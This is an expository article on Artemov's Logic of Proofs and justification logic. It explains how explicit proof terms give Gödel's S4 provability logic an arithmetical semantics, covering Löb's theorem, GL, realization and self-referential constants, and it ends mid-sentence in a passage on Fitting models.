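# The Logic of Proofs and Justification Logic: Explicit Proofs as a Semantics for Provability

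## Why did Gödel's logic of provability lack an exact meaning?

The Logic of Proofs (LP) is a formal system whose formulas include t:F, read "t is a proof of F". Sergei Artemov first presented it in 1994 and published full proofs of its main theorems in a 1995 technical report. LP grew into a wider family called justification logic, in which t can be any kind of justification, such as the evidence behind a belief. Older logics of provability have only the formula □F, which means "F is provable" without specifying a particular proof.

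In 1933, Kurt Gödel wrote down a short list of laws for the phrase "is provable" and used them to explain intuitionistic logic. He noticed at once that the laws conflict with provability in a fixed formal system of arithmetic, and for some sixty years it remained unclear exactly which notion of proof they describe. Artemov built LP to settle this question.

### Truth as having a proof

Intuitionism is the school of mathematics that L. E. J. Brouwer founded, and for Brouwer a mathematical statement is true when there is a proof of it. Arend Heyting gave axioms for the resulting propositional logic in 1930. Over the next few years he and Andrei Kolmogorov explained informally what counts as a proof of a compound statement. Their account, the Brouwer–Heyting–Kolmogorov (BHK) reading, has four clauses:

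- To prove "A and B", one must prove A and also prove B.
- To prove "A or B", one must prove at least one of the two and show which.
- To prove "A implies B", one must give a construction that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.
- Falsehood, written ⊥, has no proof. "Not A" is short for "A implies ⊥".

The law of excluded middle, "A or not A", no longer holds automatically on this reading, because to assert it of an unsolved problem one would already have to have a proof or a refutation.

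The BHK clauses leave "proof" and "construction" undefined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justification Logic* (2011) notes that it would make little sense to take these as proofs in an intuitionistic system, since the clauses are supposed to specify that system. In *Explicit Provability*, Artemov (1998) therefore separates two projects that share the BHK name. Heyting explained intuitionistic logic in intuitionistic terms. Kolmogorov wanted to explain it through the ordinary problem solutions of classical mathematics, so that a mathematician who does not accept intuitionism could still say what its theorems mean.

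Gödel's 1933 paper belongs to Kolmogorov's project. Gödel took classical propositional logic and added the operator □, with laws that make up the system now called S4:

- all axioms and rules of classical propositional logic;
- □(F → G) → (□F → □G): if an implication and its premise are provable, so is its conclusion;
- □F → F, the principle of reflection: whatever is provable is true;
- □F → □□F: whatever is provable is provably provable;
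- the rule of necessitation: if F is a theorem, then □F is a theorem.

He then translated intuitionistic formulas into this language by putting □ in front of every subformula. The formula p → p becomes □(□p → □p), which S4 proves immediately. Excluded middle, p ∨ ¬p, becomes □(□p ∨ □¬□p), which S4 does not prove. Gödel showed that the translation turns every intuitionistic theorem into a theorem of S4, and he conjectured the converse, which J. C. C. McKinsey and Alfred Tarski later established. So intuitionistic propositional logic proves a formula exactly when S4 proves its translation. (Ivan Orlov had published the same modal laws and much the same translation in 1928, over a base weaker than classical logic.)

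This would explain intuitionistic logic in classical terms if one could say what □ stands for.

### Proofs as numbers

The obvious candidate for an exact meaning is provability in some standard theory, usually Peano Arithmetic (PA). PA is the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers, with axioms for zero, successor, addition, multiplication and induction. Its formulas are only about numbers, but formulas and proofs are finite strings of symbols, and we can give every string a number as its code. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) gives a string of n characters a code of roughly 2ⁿ.

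With a coding fixed, "x is the code of a PA-proof of F" becomes a statement about numbers, written Proof(x, F). A mechanical procedure can check it by decoding x, confirming that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines, and looking for F among the lines. The check is simple enough that, for each number n, PA proves Proof(n, F) if it is true and proves its negation if it is false. The provability of F is then the statement that some x satisfies Proof(x, F), which is the natural reading of □F.

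Let Con(PA) be the sentence that no number codes a PA-proof of 0=1. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that PA, if consistent, does not prove Con(PA). The conflict with S4 takes four steps:

1. Reflection, applied to ⊥, gives □⊥ → ⊥.
2. Necessitation turns this into □(□⊥ → ⊥).
3. In arithmetic, let ⊥ be 0=1. Then □⊥ → ⊥ becomes "if 0=1 has a PA-proof, then 0=1". PA refutes 0=1, so within PA this is equivalent to Con(PA).
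4. Line 2 therefore means that PA proves Con(PA), which contradicts the second incompleteness theorem.

Every instance of reflection, □F → F, is true because the theorems of PA are true of the natural numbers. Necessitation also holds, because whenever PA proves F, it also proves that F is provable. But combining the two fails because it requires PA to prove reflection.

A model of PA is a structure in which its axioms hold. The ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, … form one such model. Others, called nonstandard, contain all of these numbers and also elements larger than every one of them. PA proves exactly the sentences that hold in all its models. Since PA does not prove Con(PA), there is a model in which Con(PA) fails, and in that model some element c satisfies Proof(c, 0=1). PA refutes Proof(n, 0=1) for each ordinary number n, so c must be nonstandard, and no derivation corresponds to it.

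In *Operations on proofs that can be specified by means of modal logic*, Artemov traces the main difficulty to the words "some x" in the statement "some x is a proof of F". This statement can hold in a model even when x does not correspond to a real PA-derivation, so PA cannot prove in general that the statement implies F.

### Löb's theorem and the logic GL

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, states that PA proves □F → F only when PA already proves F. Reflection is therefore unprovable in PA for every sentence that PA does not prove, not just for ⊥.

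The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives a short proof from three facts about provability in PA: (a) if PA proves F, it proves □F; (b) PA proves □(F → G) → (□F → □G); (c) PA proves □F → □□F. It also needs Gödel's diagonal lemma, which guarantees that for any arithmetical property there is a sentence that PA proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence's own code has the property. Suppose PA proves □F → F.

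1. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence B for which PA proves B ↔ (□B → F).
2. Facts (a) and (b) give □B → □(□B → F), and a second use of (b) gives □B → (□□B → □F).
3. Fact (c) gives □B → □□B, so PA proves □B → □F.
4. With the supposition, PA proves □B → F.
5. By line 1 this is equivalent to B, so PA proves B. By (a) it proves □B, and by line 4 it proves F.

With ⊥ for F, the theorem yields the second incompleteness theorem again: if PA proved Con(PA), it would prove 0=1.

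PA also proves a formal version of the theorem, □(□F → F) → □F, known as Löb's principle. Gödel–Löb logic, or GL, consists of classical propositional logic, the distribution law □(F → G) → (□F → □G), Löb's principle, and the rule of necessitation. The law □F → □□F then follows. So GL and S4 differ in one place: GL has Löb's principle where S4 has reflection. Nobody can have both. If one adds reflection to GL as an axiom, then for any formula F whatever:

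1. □F → F is an axiom, so necessitation gives □(□F → F).
2. Löb's principle gives □F, and reflection gives F.

Every formula becomes a theorem.

Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL is complete for provability in PA. We can translate a modal formula into arithmetic by replacing each propositional letter with an arithmetical sentence and reading □ as provability in PA. GL proves a formula if and only if PA proves all its translations. In the hard direction, a formula that GL does not prove fails at the root of some finite tree of possible worlds. Solovay simulated this tree with arithmetical sentences, which give a translation that PA does not prove. Saitou and Noguchi have checked the whole argument in the proof assistant Lean, together with Löb's theorem and the second incompleteness theorem.

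Solovay also determined which modal principles are true of PA-provability, whether or not PA proves them. They are the formulas derivable from the theorems of GL and all instances of reflection using modus ponens but not necessitation. This agrees with the diagnosis above that reflection is true and becomes harmful only when a □ is put in front of it.

In *On Two Models of Provability*, Artemov (2007) writes that Gödel's paper left two problems. Formal provability was "a provability semantics without a calculus", and S4 was "a provability calculus without a provability semantics". Solovay solved the first by identifying the logic that the provability predicate obeys. That logic was not S4, which still had no corresponding predicate.

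Replacing PA by another theory does not help, because Solovay's theorem holds for a wide range of theories, including ones much weaker than PA, and the provability logic is GL each time. One can also change the provability predicate. In Andrzej Mostowski's variant, F is provable when some number codes a proof of F and does not code a proof of 0=1. PA then proves trivially that 0=1 is unprovable in this sense, as *Mathematical semantics of intuitionistic logic* (2015) notes, so the four-step conflict above disappears.

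But PA cannot prove full reflection for any such predicate. Let P be any arithmetical formula for which PA proves P(F) whenever it proves F, which is roughly the minimum requirement for a provability predicate. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence B that PA proves equivalent to ¬P(B). If PA also proved P(B) → B, it would prove P(B) → ¬P(B), hence ¬P(B), and hence B. It would then prove P(B) too, and be inconsistent. Therefore, interpreting □ as a different arithmetical predicate cannot give S4 a provability reading.

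### Reading □ as "true and provable"

One repair avoids this argument by not translating □ as a predicate. It reads □F as "F, and F is provable in PA", so the translation contains the sentence F itself as well as a statement about its code. By Tarski's theorem, arithmetic cannot define its own truth, so no single arithmetical formula can express this reading for all sentences F. The diagonal lemma therefore does not apply.

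Under this reading reflection is trivial, since F follows from "F and something else". Necessitation holds too: if PA proves F, it proves that F is provable, and hence the conjunction. The other laws of S4 follow from Löb's three facts. The reading also validates a principle that S4 does not prove:

□(□(F → □F) → F) → F

S4 with this extra axiom is Grzegorczyk's logic, or Grz. In *Monadic intuitionistic and modal logics admitting provability interpretations*, Bezhanishvili et al. (2021) credit Robert Goldblatt, George Boolos, and, jointly, Alexander Kuznetsov and Alexei Muravitsky with connecting Grz to GL. Grz proves a modal formula exactly when GL proves the formula obtained by replacing each □F with F ∧ □F. By Solovay's theorem, Grz is therefore the exact logic of "true and provable".

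This approach seems to succeed for intuitionistic logic. Andrzej Grzegorczyk had shown that Gödel's translation embeds intuitionistic propositional logic in Grz just as it does in S4. Together, the results imply that a formula is an intuitionistic theorem if and only if PA proves every arithmetical instance of its translation, with □ read as "true and provable". The mathematics is correct, and it gives intuitionistic propositional logic an exact provability model.

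Artemov nevertheless gives this reading only limited foundational weight, because "classically true and formally provable" is a non-constructive notion. An intuitionist holds that a statement is true because there is a proof of it, whereas here classical truth is a separate condition beside provability. In reflection, F follows from □F only because the reading of □F already includes F, and the existence of a proof contributes nothing. Artemov adds that the embedding comes no closer to the BHK reading. This objection seems right. Under BHK, a proof of "A implies B" is a construction that operates on proofs of A, but the "true and provable" reading has no such operations, because proofs enter it only through the phrase "some x". The reading also proves too much to be an account of S4, because it validates the extra axiom.

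In a 1938 lecture in Vienna, Gödel had suggested another solution. He proposed using statements of the form "t is a proof of F" in place of □F, but the lecture remained unpublished until 1995.

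## What is the Logic of Proofs, and what does it say about arithmetic?

Gödel devoted the smaller part of his 1938 lecture, now known as the "Lecture at Zilsel's", to provability. Hämeen-Anttila (2020), in *Gödel on Intuitionism and Constructive Foundations of Mathematics*, describes the lecture as a call to extend David Hilbert's programme, which aimed to secure classical mathematics through elementary consistency proofs. In the part on provability, Gödel sketched two operations on proofs, both of which already occur in the proof of the second incompleteness theorem. One combines a proof of an implication with a proof of its premise. The other turns a proof of F into a proof that the original is a proof of F. Gödel gave no exact definitions, and Artemov later found that recovering all of S4 requires a third operation.

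Artemov had independently reached the idea of explicit proofs by the time the lecture appeared in print, in the third volume of Gödel's *Collected Works*. In 1992 he and Tyko Strassen published a "basic" logic of proofs, which had formulas for "t is a proof of F" but no operations for combining proofs. LP added these operations, and Artemov's *Explicit Provability and Constructive Semantics* (2001) gives the full journal account of it.

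### Reflection for a specific proof

The advantage of naming the proof is that reflection becomes provable. Take any arithmetical sentence F and any particular number n. PA proves Proof(n, F) → F, for one of two reasons:

- If n codes a proof of F, then PA proves F, and therefore proves any implication that ends in F.
- If n does not code a proof of F, then PA proves ¬Proof(n, F), because checking a given number is a finite computation. PA therefore proves any implication that begins with Proof(n, F).

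This is explicit reflection. It holds for every F, including false sentences and sentences that PA can neither prove nor refute.

The same argument fails for □F → F in the second case, where F has no proof. The argument would then need PA to prove ¬□F, which PA doesn't prove for any sentence F. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so a PA-proof that F is unprovable would give a PA-proof of Con(PA).

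### The language and axioms

LP has two kinds of expression, proof terms and formulas. Proof terms are built from variables x, y, z, … and constants a, b, c, … using the operations · (application), + (sum) and ! (proof checking). Formulas are built as in classical propositional logic, except that t:F is also a formula whenever t is a term and F is a formula. Since F may itself contain terms, the language includes statements such as x:(y:F), which means "x is a proof that y is a proof of F".

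The axioms are those of classical propositional logic together with:

- t:F → F (explicit reflection);
- s:(F → G) → (t:F → (s·t):G) (application);
- t:F → !t:(t:F) (proof checking);
- s:F → (s+t):F and t:F → (s+t):F (sum).

The Logic of Proofs has two rules: modus ponens, and a rule that allows us to write down c:A whenever c is a constant and A is an axiom. Constants therefore stand for proofs of axioms. The list of formulas c:A that a derivation introduces by the second rule is its constant specification.

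If we replace every term with □, the first three axioms become the three modal laws of S4, and the sum axioms become the trivial □F → □F. But a single prefix "t:" does not behave like □. LP does not prove t:(F → G) → (t:F → t:G), because applying a proof s of F → G to a proof t of F generally gives a new proof of G, s·t.

In PA all three operations are computations on actual derivations. A derivation counts here as a proof of every formula that occurs in it as a line. If s and t are derivations, then s·t is a derivation of every G for which s contains some F → G and t contains F. One can build it by writing s, then t, then each such G, which follows by modus ponens. The sum s+t is s followed by t, so it proves whatever either proves. To compute !t, a program checks t line by line and writes a PA-derivation of the sentence "t is a proof of F" for each F that t proves.

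### Internalization

If LP proves F, then LP also proves p:F for some term p, which can be shown by induction on the derivation of F. LP therefore needs no general counterpart of S4's necessitation rule.

- If F is an axiom, choose a constant c. The second rule gives c:F.
- If F has the form c:A and came from the second rule, the proof-checking axiom gives !c:(c:A).
- If F came by modus ponens from G → F and G, then by the induction hypothesis there are terms u and v for which LP proves u:(G → F) and v:G. The application axiom gives (u·v):F.

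The resulting term records the structure of the derivation, with a constant for each axiom and a dot for each use of modus ponens. The argument extends to derivations from assumptions. If B follows from A₁, …, Aₙ, then t:B follows from x₁:A₁, …, xₙ:Aₙ for some term t built from the variables x₁, …, xₙ and constants.

For example, A ∧ B follows from A and B. To internalize this:

1. A → (B → A ∧ B) is a propositional axiom.
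2. The second rule gives c:(A → (B → A ∧ B)).
3. Application gives x:A → (c·x):(B → A ∧ B).
4. A further application gives x:A → (y:B → ((c·x)·y):(A ∧ B)).
5. By propositional logic, x:A ∧ y:B → ((c·x)·y):(A ∧ B).

In modal logic the last line is □A ∧ □B → □(A ∧ B), which means that if A and B each have a proof, so does their conjunction. The LP version also shows how to construct that proof.

### Why a proof must be able to prove several formulas

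None of this used +. The sum becomes necessary when we know that one of two proofs works but not which. Let a prove A → A ∨ B and let b prove B → A ∨ B. Then LP proves

x:A ∨ y:B → (a·x + b·y):(A ∨ B).

If x is a proof of A, the left part of the sum proves A ∨ B, and if y is a proof of B, the right part does. Artemov shows that no term without + can prove A ∨ B in both cases when A and B are different propositional letters and x and y are different variables.

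The sum has a consequence that may look odd. If s proves F and t proves G, then s+t proves both F and G, even when these are quite different formulas. Many logicians would rather credit a derivation only with its last line. On that convention each proof has exactly one conclusion, and the formula

x:⊤ → ¬x:(⊤ ∧ ⊤)

is valid, where ⊤ is any fixed tautology. The formulas ⊤ and ⊤ ∧ ⊤ are equivalent, but they are different strings of symbols, so no proof ends in both. Now replace "x:" by □. The result is □⊤ → ¬□(⊤ ∧ ⊤). A normal modal logic is one that contains classical logic and the distribution law and is closed under necessitation. Every such logic proves both □⊤ and □(⊤ ∧ ⊤), so it would become inconsistent if we added this formula.

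Single-conclusion proofs have their own logic. Vladimir Krupski's *The single-conclusion proof logic and inference rules specification* (2001) studies a system without + that has an extra axiom expressing, in propositional terms, that two formulas with the same proof must be identical. The system is decidable and complete for single-conclusion proofs in arithmetic, but it has no modal counterpart, so it cannot explain S4.

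Whether proofs have one conclusion or several makes little difference to the derivations themselves, since we can turn a proof p of F₁, …, Fₙ into n single-conclusion proofs by pairing p with the number of each formula. The choice matters because S4 expresses provability without tracking which line of which derivation proves a formula.

### What the completeness theorem states

An arithmetical interpretation turns each LP formula F into an arithmetical sentence F*. To specify one, we choose an arithmetical sentence for each propositional letter, a number for each proof variable and constant, and a proof predicate. The predicate need not be the standard Proof(x, F), but it must be what Artemov calls normal:

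- PA can decide, for any given number and sentence, whether the predicate holds of them, and the sentences that have proofs are exactly the theorems of PA.
- Each number proves only finitely many sentences, and there is an algorithm that lists them.
- For any two proofs there is a third that proves everything the two of them prove.

These conditions guarantee that there are computable functions to interpret ·, + and !. With them, each term t receives a number t*, and t:F becomes the sentence "t* is a proof of F*".

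Constants need one more condition. If an interpretation assigns to c a number that proves nothing, then c:A is false, although LP allows us to write it down. So we fix a finite constant specification CS and consider only interpretations that make all its formulas true. The arithmetical completeness theorem then states that the following are equivalent:

1. LP derives F using only the formulas c:A in CS.
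2. PA proves F* under every interpretation that makes CS true.
3. F* is true under every interpretation that makes CS true.

The equivalence of the last two has no analogue for GL, since reflection for □ is true under every interpretation but not provable.

To go from the first statement to the second, one checks the axioms, and explicit reflection is the case argument given earlier. The converse requires, for each formula F that LP does not derive, an interpretation under which F* is false. Artemov's 1998 construction runs as follows when CS is empty:

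1. Put F on a list of formulas to make false, and start an empty list of formulas to make true. Then break formulas down. If t:A is to be true, A must be true too. If (s+t):A is to be false, so must s:A and t:A. If (s·t):B is to be false, then for every implication X → B that occurs in the formulas at hand, s:(X → B) or t:X must be false. Since LP does not derive F, some way of doing this ends without putting a formula on both lists.
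2. Extend the "true" list so that it respects the operations. Whenever it contains s:(X → Y) and t:X, for instance, add (s·t):Y. The extended list is infinite but decidable, it never meets the "false" list, and for each term t it contains only finitely many formulas t:B.
3. Interpret each term as its own code number. Define a new proof predicate that holds of x and y if x is an ordinary derivation containing y, or if x is the code of a term t and y is B* for some t:B on the "true" list. B* may itself mention the new predicate, so the definition is circular, and the diagonal lemma supplies a formula that satisfies it.
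4. Verify that PA proves the interpretation of every formula on the "true" list and refutes the interpretation of every formula on the "false" list. F is on the "false" list, so F* is false.

The new predicate attaches extra "proofs" only to sentences that PA already proves, so it still enumerates exactly the theorems of PA. The search in the first step always terminates, so it also gives a decision procedure for LP without constants.

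The proof relies heavily on the freedom to choose the proof predicate. The laws of LP hold for ordinary derivations in PA, but the counterexample to an underivable formula may involve a predicate constructed for that formula. In some cases the ordinary predicate would not work. For example, LP allows specifications like c:A(c), in which the axiom A mentions the constant c. If a number n interpreted c under the ordinary coding, n would code a derivation containing the numeral for n. That numeral, written as a zero followed by n successor symbols, has more than n symbols, and the code of a string is much larger than its length, so no such n exists. Every constant specification still has an interpretation that makes it true, because one can tailor the proof predicate to it.

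The result does not depend on the full strength of PA. Artemov reports that Evan Goris proved soundness and completeness for Samuel Buss's weak arithmetic S¹₂, where the operations on proofs run in polynomial time.

### Are three operations enough?

One might suspect that ·, + and ! are an arbitrary selection. To test this, one needs a way to describe operations on proofs that does not presuppose the three. Artemov (1996), in *Proof Realization of Intuitionistic and Modal Logics*, uses formulas C → □G, where C is a condition on some given proofs x₁, …, xₙ and □G states that G has a proof. Application, for instance, corresponds to

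x₁:(F → G) ∧ x₂:F → □G.

If such a formula is valid in arithmetic, it specifies an operation that finds a proof of G from proofs that meet condition C. Artemov showed that LP then proves C → t:G for some term t. So the three operations play a role for proofs like that of a complete set of connectives, such as "and" and "not", for truth functions.

The theorem allows the condition C to use the information that something is a proof, but not that something is not a proof. It therefore leaves out ¬x:F → □¬x:F, which is also valid because if a number does not code a proof of F, PA proves that it does not. In 1996 Artemov called the treatment of such negative information a challenging open problem.

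### Putting both notions in one logic

A formula like ¬x:F → □¬x:F cannot be written in LP or GL alone, because it uses both t:F and □F. Artemov's 1994 paper *Logic of Proofs*, which does not contain LP despite its title, presented B, the logic of such mixed formulas without operations on proofs. Tatiana Yavorskaya (Sidon) then combined all of GL and LP in LPP, which adds two operations, one turning a proof of F into a proof of □F and the other turning a proof of □F into a proof of F.

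Nogina (2014), in *On Logic of Formal Provability and Explicit Proofs*, shows how to do without the extra operations. Her system GLA has all the axioms and rules of GL and LP, constants for all the axioms, and the following principles:

- t:F → □F. If t is a proof of F, then F is provable.
- ¬t:F → □¬t:F. If t is not a proof of F, this fact is provable.
- t:□F → F. If t is a proof that F is provable, then F is true.
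- The reflection rule: if □F is a theorem, then F is a theorem.

The third principle also holds in arithmetic by an argument by cases. If the number t* codes a PA-proof of □F, then □F is true, so PA proves F. If it does not, PA refutes the premise. The reflection rule requires only that the theorems of PA are true, because if PA proves □F, then F has a proof.

Yavorskaya's first operation is now easy to build from the old ones. Let the constant a prove the axiom x:F → □F. If x:F holds, then !x proves x:F, so a·!x proves □F. A similar term built from t:□F → F gives the operation in the other direction. Nogina derives t:□F → F from the other postulates but keeps it as an axiom because internalization requires it to have its own constants.

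For any finite constant specification, GLA is sound and complete for PA in the same sense as LP, with □ read as provability. We can therefore use GLA to determine exactly how explicit proof and provability differ.

When F is ⊥, explicit reflection becomes t:⊥ → ⊥, which is the same as ¬t:⊥. So for every term t, GLA proves that t is not a proof of a contradiction, and by necessitation it also proves □¬t:⊥. But GLA does not prove ¬□⊥. If it did, then by soundness PA would prove Con(PA), contrary to the second incompleteness theorem.

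The GLA theorem ¬x:⊥, where x is a variable, does not express the consistency of PA, although it looks like a statement that nothing is a proof of ⊥. Each interpretation replaces x with one particular number, so the theorem corresponds to infinitely many separate PA-theorems: ¬Proof(0, 0=1), ¬Proof(1, 0=1), and so on. Con(PA) covers all numbers in a single sentence, and PA cannot derive it from the separate theorems.

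The position of the quantifier also matters in the mixed principles. GLA proves t:□F → F but not □t:F → F. When F is ⊥, the second formula is again equivalent to Con(PA), because PA refutes t:⊥ and so □t:⊥ is equivalent to □⊥.

LP by itself has no formula for consistency. As Artemov points out, if the propositional letters stand for decidable sentences, then every formula of LP becomes a decidable sentence, whereas Con(PA) quantifies over all numbers. So LP cannot express the second incompleteness theorem, which in GL is ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥. GL can express that a proof exists, but it cannot refer to that proof, describe how it was built from other proofs, or distinguish it from another proof of the same sentence.

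Expressing some facts requires both □ and explicit proofs. For example, if p does not prove F, then it is provable that p does not prove F, which is written ¬p:F → □¬p:F. The corresponding principle with □ alone, ¬□F → □¬□F, is false for F = ⊥. The version with explicit proofs alone, ¬p:F → t:(¬p:F) with one t for all sentences F, also fails, because there are infinitely many sentences that p does not prove, and a single proof t has only finitely many conclusions.

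Löb's principle, □(□F → F) → □F, is another case. Nogina shows that one can make the outer boxes explicit: for some term l(x), GLA proves x:(□F → F) → l(x):F, so that there is a uniform way of turning a proof of reflection for F into a proof of F. The inner □ has to stay. If we replace it by a term u and take ⊥ for F, the principle becomes

x:(u:⊥ → ⊥) → v:⊥.

GLA cannot prove this for any terms u and v. Since u:⊥ → ⊥ is an axiom, it has a proof c, and substituting c for x would give a proof of ⊥. (If u contains x, the substitution changes u to another term, but explicit reflection holds for that term too.) A proof of □F → F can be converted into a proof of F, but u:F → F can have a proof even when F is a contradiction.

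## How does the Logic of Proofs give S4 a provability meaning, and how far does the method extend?

If we replace every term in a theorem of LP by □, we get a theorem of S4, because the axioms of LP turn into theorems of S4 and necessitation covers the formulas c:A. Conversely, Artemov's realization theorem states that in every theorem of S4 we can replace each □ by a proof term so that LP proves the result.

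The theorem also restricts the choice of terms. A □ is negative if it lies within the premise of an odd number of implications, counting ¬A as A → ⊥, and positive otherwise. Realization replaces negative boxes with variables and positive boxes with terms that may depend on those variables. In □A → □B, for example, the first box is negative and the second is positive. Read with quantifiers, the formula means "if some x is a proof of A, then some y is a proof of B". Skolem's method of replacing existential quantifiers with functions turns this into x:A → t(x):B, where t computes the second proof from the first.

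### How the algorithm finds the terms

Artemov's algorithm starts from a derivation in a sequent calculus for S4. A sequent A₁, …, Aₙ ⇒ B₁, …, Bₘ means that if all the formulas on the left hold, then at least one on the right holds. The derivation must not use the cut rule, which removes a lemma proved in one branch and assumed in another. A box in such a lemma would be positive in one branch and negative in the other, so the algorithm would have to replace it with both a term and a variable. Every theorem of S4 has a cut-free derivation, in which each box keeps its polarity throughout.

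The important rule is the one that puts a box on the right: from □Y₁, …, □Yₖ ⇒ Y, infer □Y₁, …, □Yₖ ⇒ □Y. All the copies of a given box in the derivation form a family, and they must all receive the same term. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Give each negative family its own variable. Do the same for any positive family that the box rule never introduces.
2. For each remaining family, count the uses of the box rule that introduce it. If there are n, replace the box by u₁ + … + uₙ, where the uᵢ are placeholders.
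3. Work from the axioms down to the final formula. At the i-th use of the box rule for a family, LP can already derive Y from y₁:Y₁, …, yₖ:Yₖ. Internalization then gives a term t, built from y₁, …, yₖ and constants, such that t:Y follows from the same assumptions. Put t in place of uᵢ everywhere. By the sum axioms, the whole sum now proves Y.

The derivation of the S4 theorem □A ∨ □B → □(□A ∨ B) treats the cases □A and □B in separate branches. Each branch introduces the outer box on the right, so that box becomes u₁ + u₂. The variables x and y replace the two boxes in the premise. The inner box on the right is positive, but x already proves A, so x can serve as its term too. In the formulas below, ":" binds more tightly than "∨".

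1. x:A → x:A ∨ B is a propositional axiom, so we may write a:(x:A → x:A ∨ B).
2. Application gives !x:(x:A) → (a·!x):(x:A ∨ B).
3. Proof checking gives x:A → !x:(x:A), hence x:A → (a·!x):(x:A ∨ B).
4. B → x:A ∨ B is also an axiom, so we may write b:(B → x:A ∨ B).
5. Application gives y:B → (b·y):(x:A ∨ B).
6. The sum axioms merge lines 3 and 5 into x:A ∨ y:B → (a·!x + b·y):(x:A ∨ B).

The constant specification consists of the two formulas in lines 1 and 4. The operation ! is needed because the conclusion includes the fact that x proves A, which needs its own proof.

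The original algorithm could take exponential time. Artemov reports that Brezhnev and Kuznets found one that runs in time polynomial in the size of the cut-free derivation and produces terms of length at most quadratic in that size.

Some realizations carry much less information than others. For example, □F ∨ □F → □F is realized by x:F ∨ y:F → (x+y):F, but also by the tautology x:F ∨ x:F → x:F. Artemov credits A. Kopylov with observing that one can realize all of S4 without +, using a single variable for all the negative boxes and a single constant. The theorem □A ∨ □B → □(A ∨ B) then becomes x:A ∨ x:B → (c·x):(A ∨ B), where c has to prove two different axioms. LP proves this formula, but the formula no longer covers the case where the possible proofs of A and B are different. So the theorem has its intended content only if different negative boxes receive different variables, as they do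 in the algorithm.

### Is this the BHK reading?

A propositional formula is an intuitionistic theorem if and only if S4 proves its Gödel translation. By realization and arithmetical completeness, S4 proves the translation if and only if some realization of it is provable in PA under every interpretation that makes the realization's constant specification true. Since PA is a classical theory, this explains intuitionistic logic in classical terms, as Kolmogorov wanted.

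Older formal versions of BHK fall short of this. In the Curry–Howard correspondence, terms of the typed λ-calculus, a notation for functions, serve as proofs. But a λ-term for F encodes a derivation of F in intuitionistic logic itself, so Artemov does not consider the correspondence an independent account of that logic. Stephen Kleene's realizability uses computable functions in place of proofs. Under a classical reading, every intuitionistic theorem is realizable, but so are some formulas that are not intuitionistic theorems.

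How closely does LP match the individual BHK clauses? Artemov's realization of (¬S ∨ T) → (S → T) is a useful test:

z:(¬x:S) ∨ y:T → (a·z + b·!y):(x:S → y:T).

The clause for "or" fits BHK well, because once z and y are particular numbers, a finite check shows which side of the disjunction holds. The clause for implication fits less closely. BHK asks for a construction that turns any proof of S into a proof of T, but here we get a PA-derivation of "if x is a proof of S, then y is a proof of T", where x is one particular number. Each value of x gives a different sentence, and a derivation has only finitely many conclusions, so no single derivation covers every x.

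Akbar Tabatabai (2018), in *Provability Interpretation of Propositional and Modal Logics*, bases an objection on this shift of quantifiers. The formula □¬□p should mean that there is one proof showing that nothing is a proof of p. LP turns it into the weaker statement that for every x there is a proof that x is not a proof of p. For example, S4 proves □¬□⊥, which is false if □ means provability in PA. Its realization, c:(¬x:⊥), is true, but only because it concerns a single number x.

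This description of LP is correct, but the second incompleteness theorem rules out the original order of quantifiers for any arithmetical reading that uses a single theory. Akbar Tabatabai's interpretation keeps the order but does not read □ as provability in one fixed theory. It uses a sequence T₀, T₁, T₂, … in which each theory proves that the one before it is sound, and it reads outer boxes as provability in later theories than inner ones. Then □¬□⊥ can mean that T₁ proves the consistency of T₀. S4 is sound and complete for this reading as well.

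Akbar Tabatabai's other objection is harder to answer. Suppose we add an operation ? with the axiom

s:(A → A) ∧ ¬t:A → ?(s,t):(¬t:A).

The proof s serves only to identify the formula A. If t does not prove A, PA can verify this, and a program can search for the verification, so ? is computable, as ! is. But the new axiom is a realization of □(A → A) ∧ ¬□A → □¬□A. Since □(A → A) is a theorem, this amounts to ¬□A → □¬□A, the characteristic axiom of the stronger modal logic S5, which S4 does not prove. Adding one operation to the language therefore changes the modal logic, even though the arithmetical proofs are the same.

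The best available reply is Artemov's theorem that ·, + and ! suffice for every operation that uses only positive information, namely that something is a proof. So the choice of LP's operations is not arbitrary. The operation ? also uses negative information, namely that something is not a proof. But PA can decide whether t is a proof of A, so arithmetic gives no reason to admit only positive information. S4 is therefore the logic of explicit proofs for operations that use only positive information, and this restriction needs a justification from outside arithmetic.

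### Proofs that mention themselves

In the third step of the algorithm, a constant c may prove an axiom that contains the placeholder uᵢ. If the term t that replaces uᵢ contains c, the result is a formula c:A(c), in which c proves a statement about itself. Kuznets showed that some S4 theorems, such as ¬□¬(S → □S), cannot be realized without such constants.

Gass and Studer (2019), in *Self-referentiality in Justification Logic*, use the equivalent formula ¬□(P ∧ ¬□P), which makes the circle easier to see. It states that "P is true but has no proof" cannot itself have a proof. Suppose x were a proof of it. From x we could extract a proof of P by applying a constant c that proves "P and … implies P". So the box in ¬□P has to become c·x, and the axiom that c proves is

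P ∧ ¬(c·x):P → P,

which contains c. The rest is quick. If x:(P ∧ ¬(c·x):P), then application gives (c·x):P, while reflection gives ¬(c·x):P, a contradiction.

Under the ordinary coding, the numeral of a derivation's code is too long to appear in the derivation itself, so Artemov's semantics relies on specially built proof predicates. His 1995 version avoided this problem by interpreting terms as definable names of computable values instead of numerals, since a name can be much shorter than the derivation it stands for.

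Intuitionistic logic also requires self-reference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Junhua Yu's proof that every realization of ¬¬(¬¬p → p) requires it, and that some theorems containing only implication do too. This may partly explain why earlier attempts to define BHK proofs step by step, from simpler formulas to more complex ones, failed.

### From proofs to reasons

The realization algorithm uses the axioms of LP but not the internal structure of proofs. So t:F can equally mean "t is a reason to believe F", with axioms chosen to suit the kind of reason. Justification logic generalizes LP in this way. Its basic system, J, keeps application, sum and constants for axioms, and corresponds to K, the smallest normal modal logic. J omits t:F → F because evidence can be misleading. Adding that axiom gives the counterpart of the modal logic T, adding ! gives the counterpart of K4,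 and adding both gives LP.

Melvin Fitting's models for these logics extend the possible-worlds models of modal logic. A Fitting model has a set of worlds, an accessibility relation, a truth assignment for propositional letters at each world, and an evidence function E. The set E(t,F) contains the worlds at which t is relevant evidence for F, in the way that testimony can be admissible in court without being conclusive. The formula t:F is true at a world w if both of these hold:

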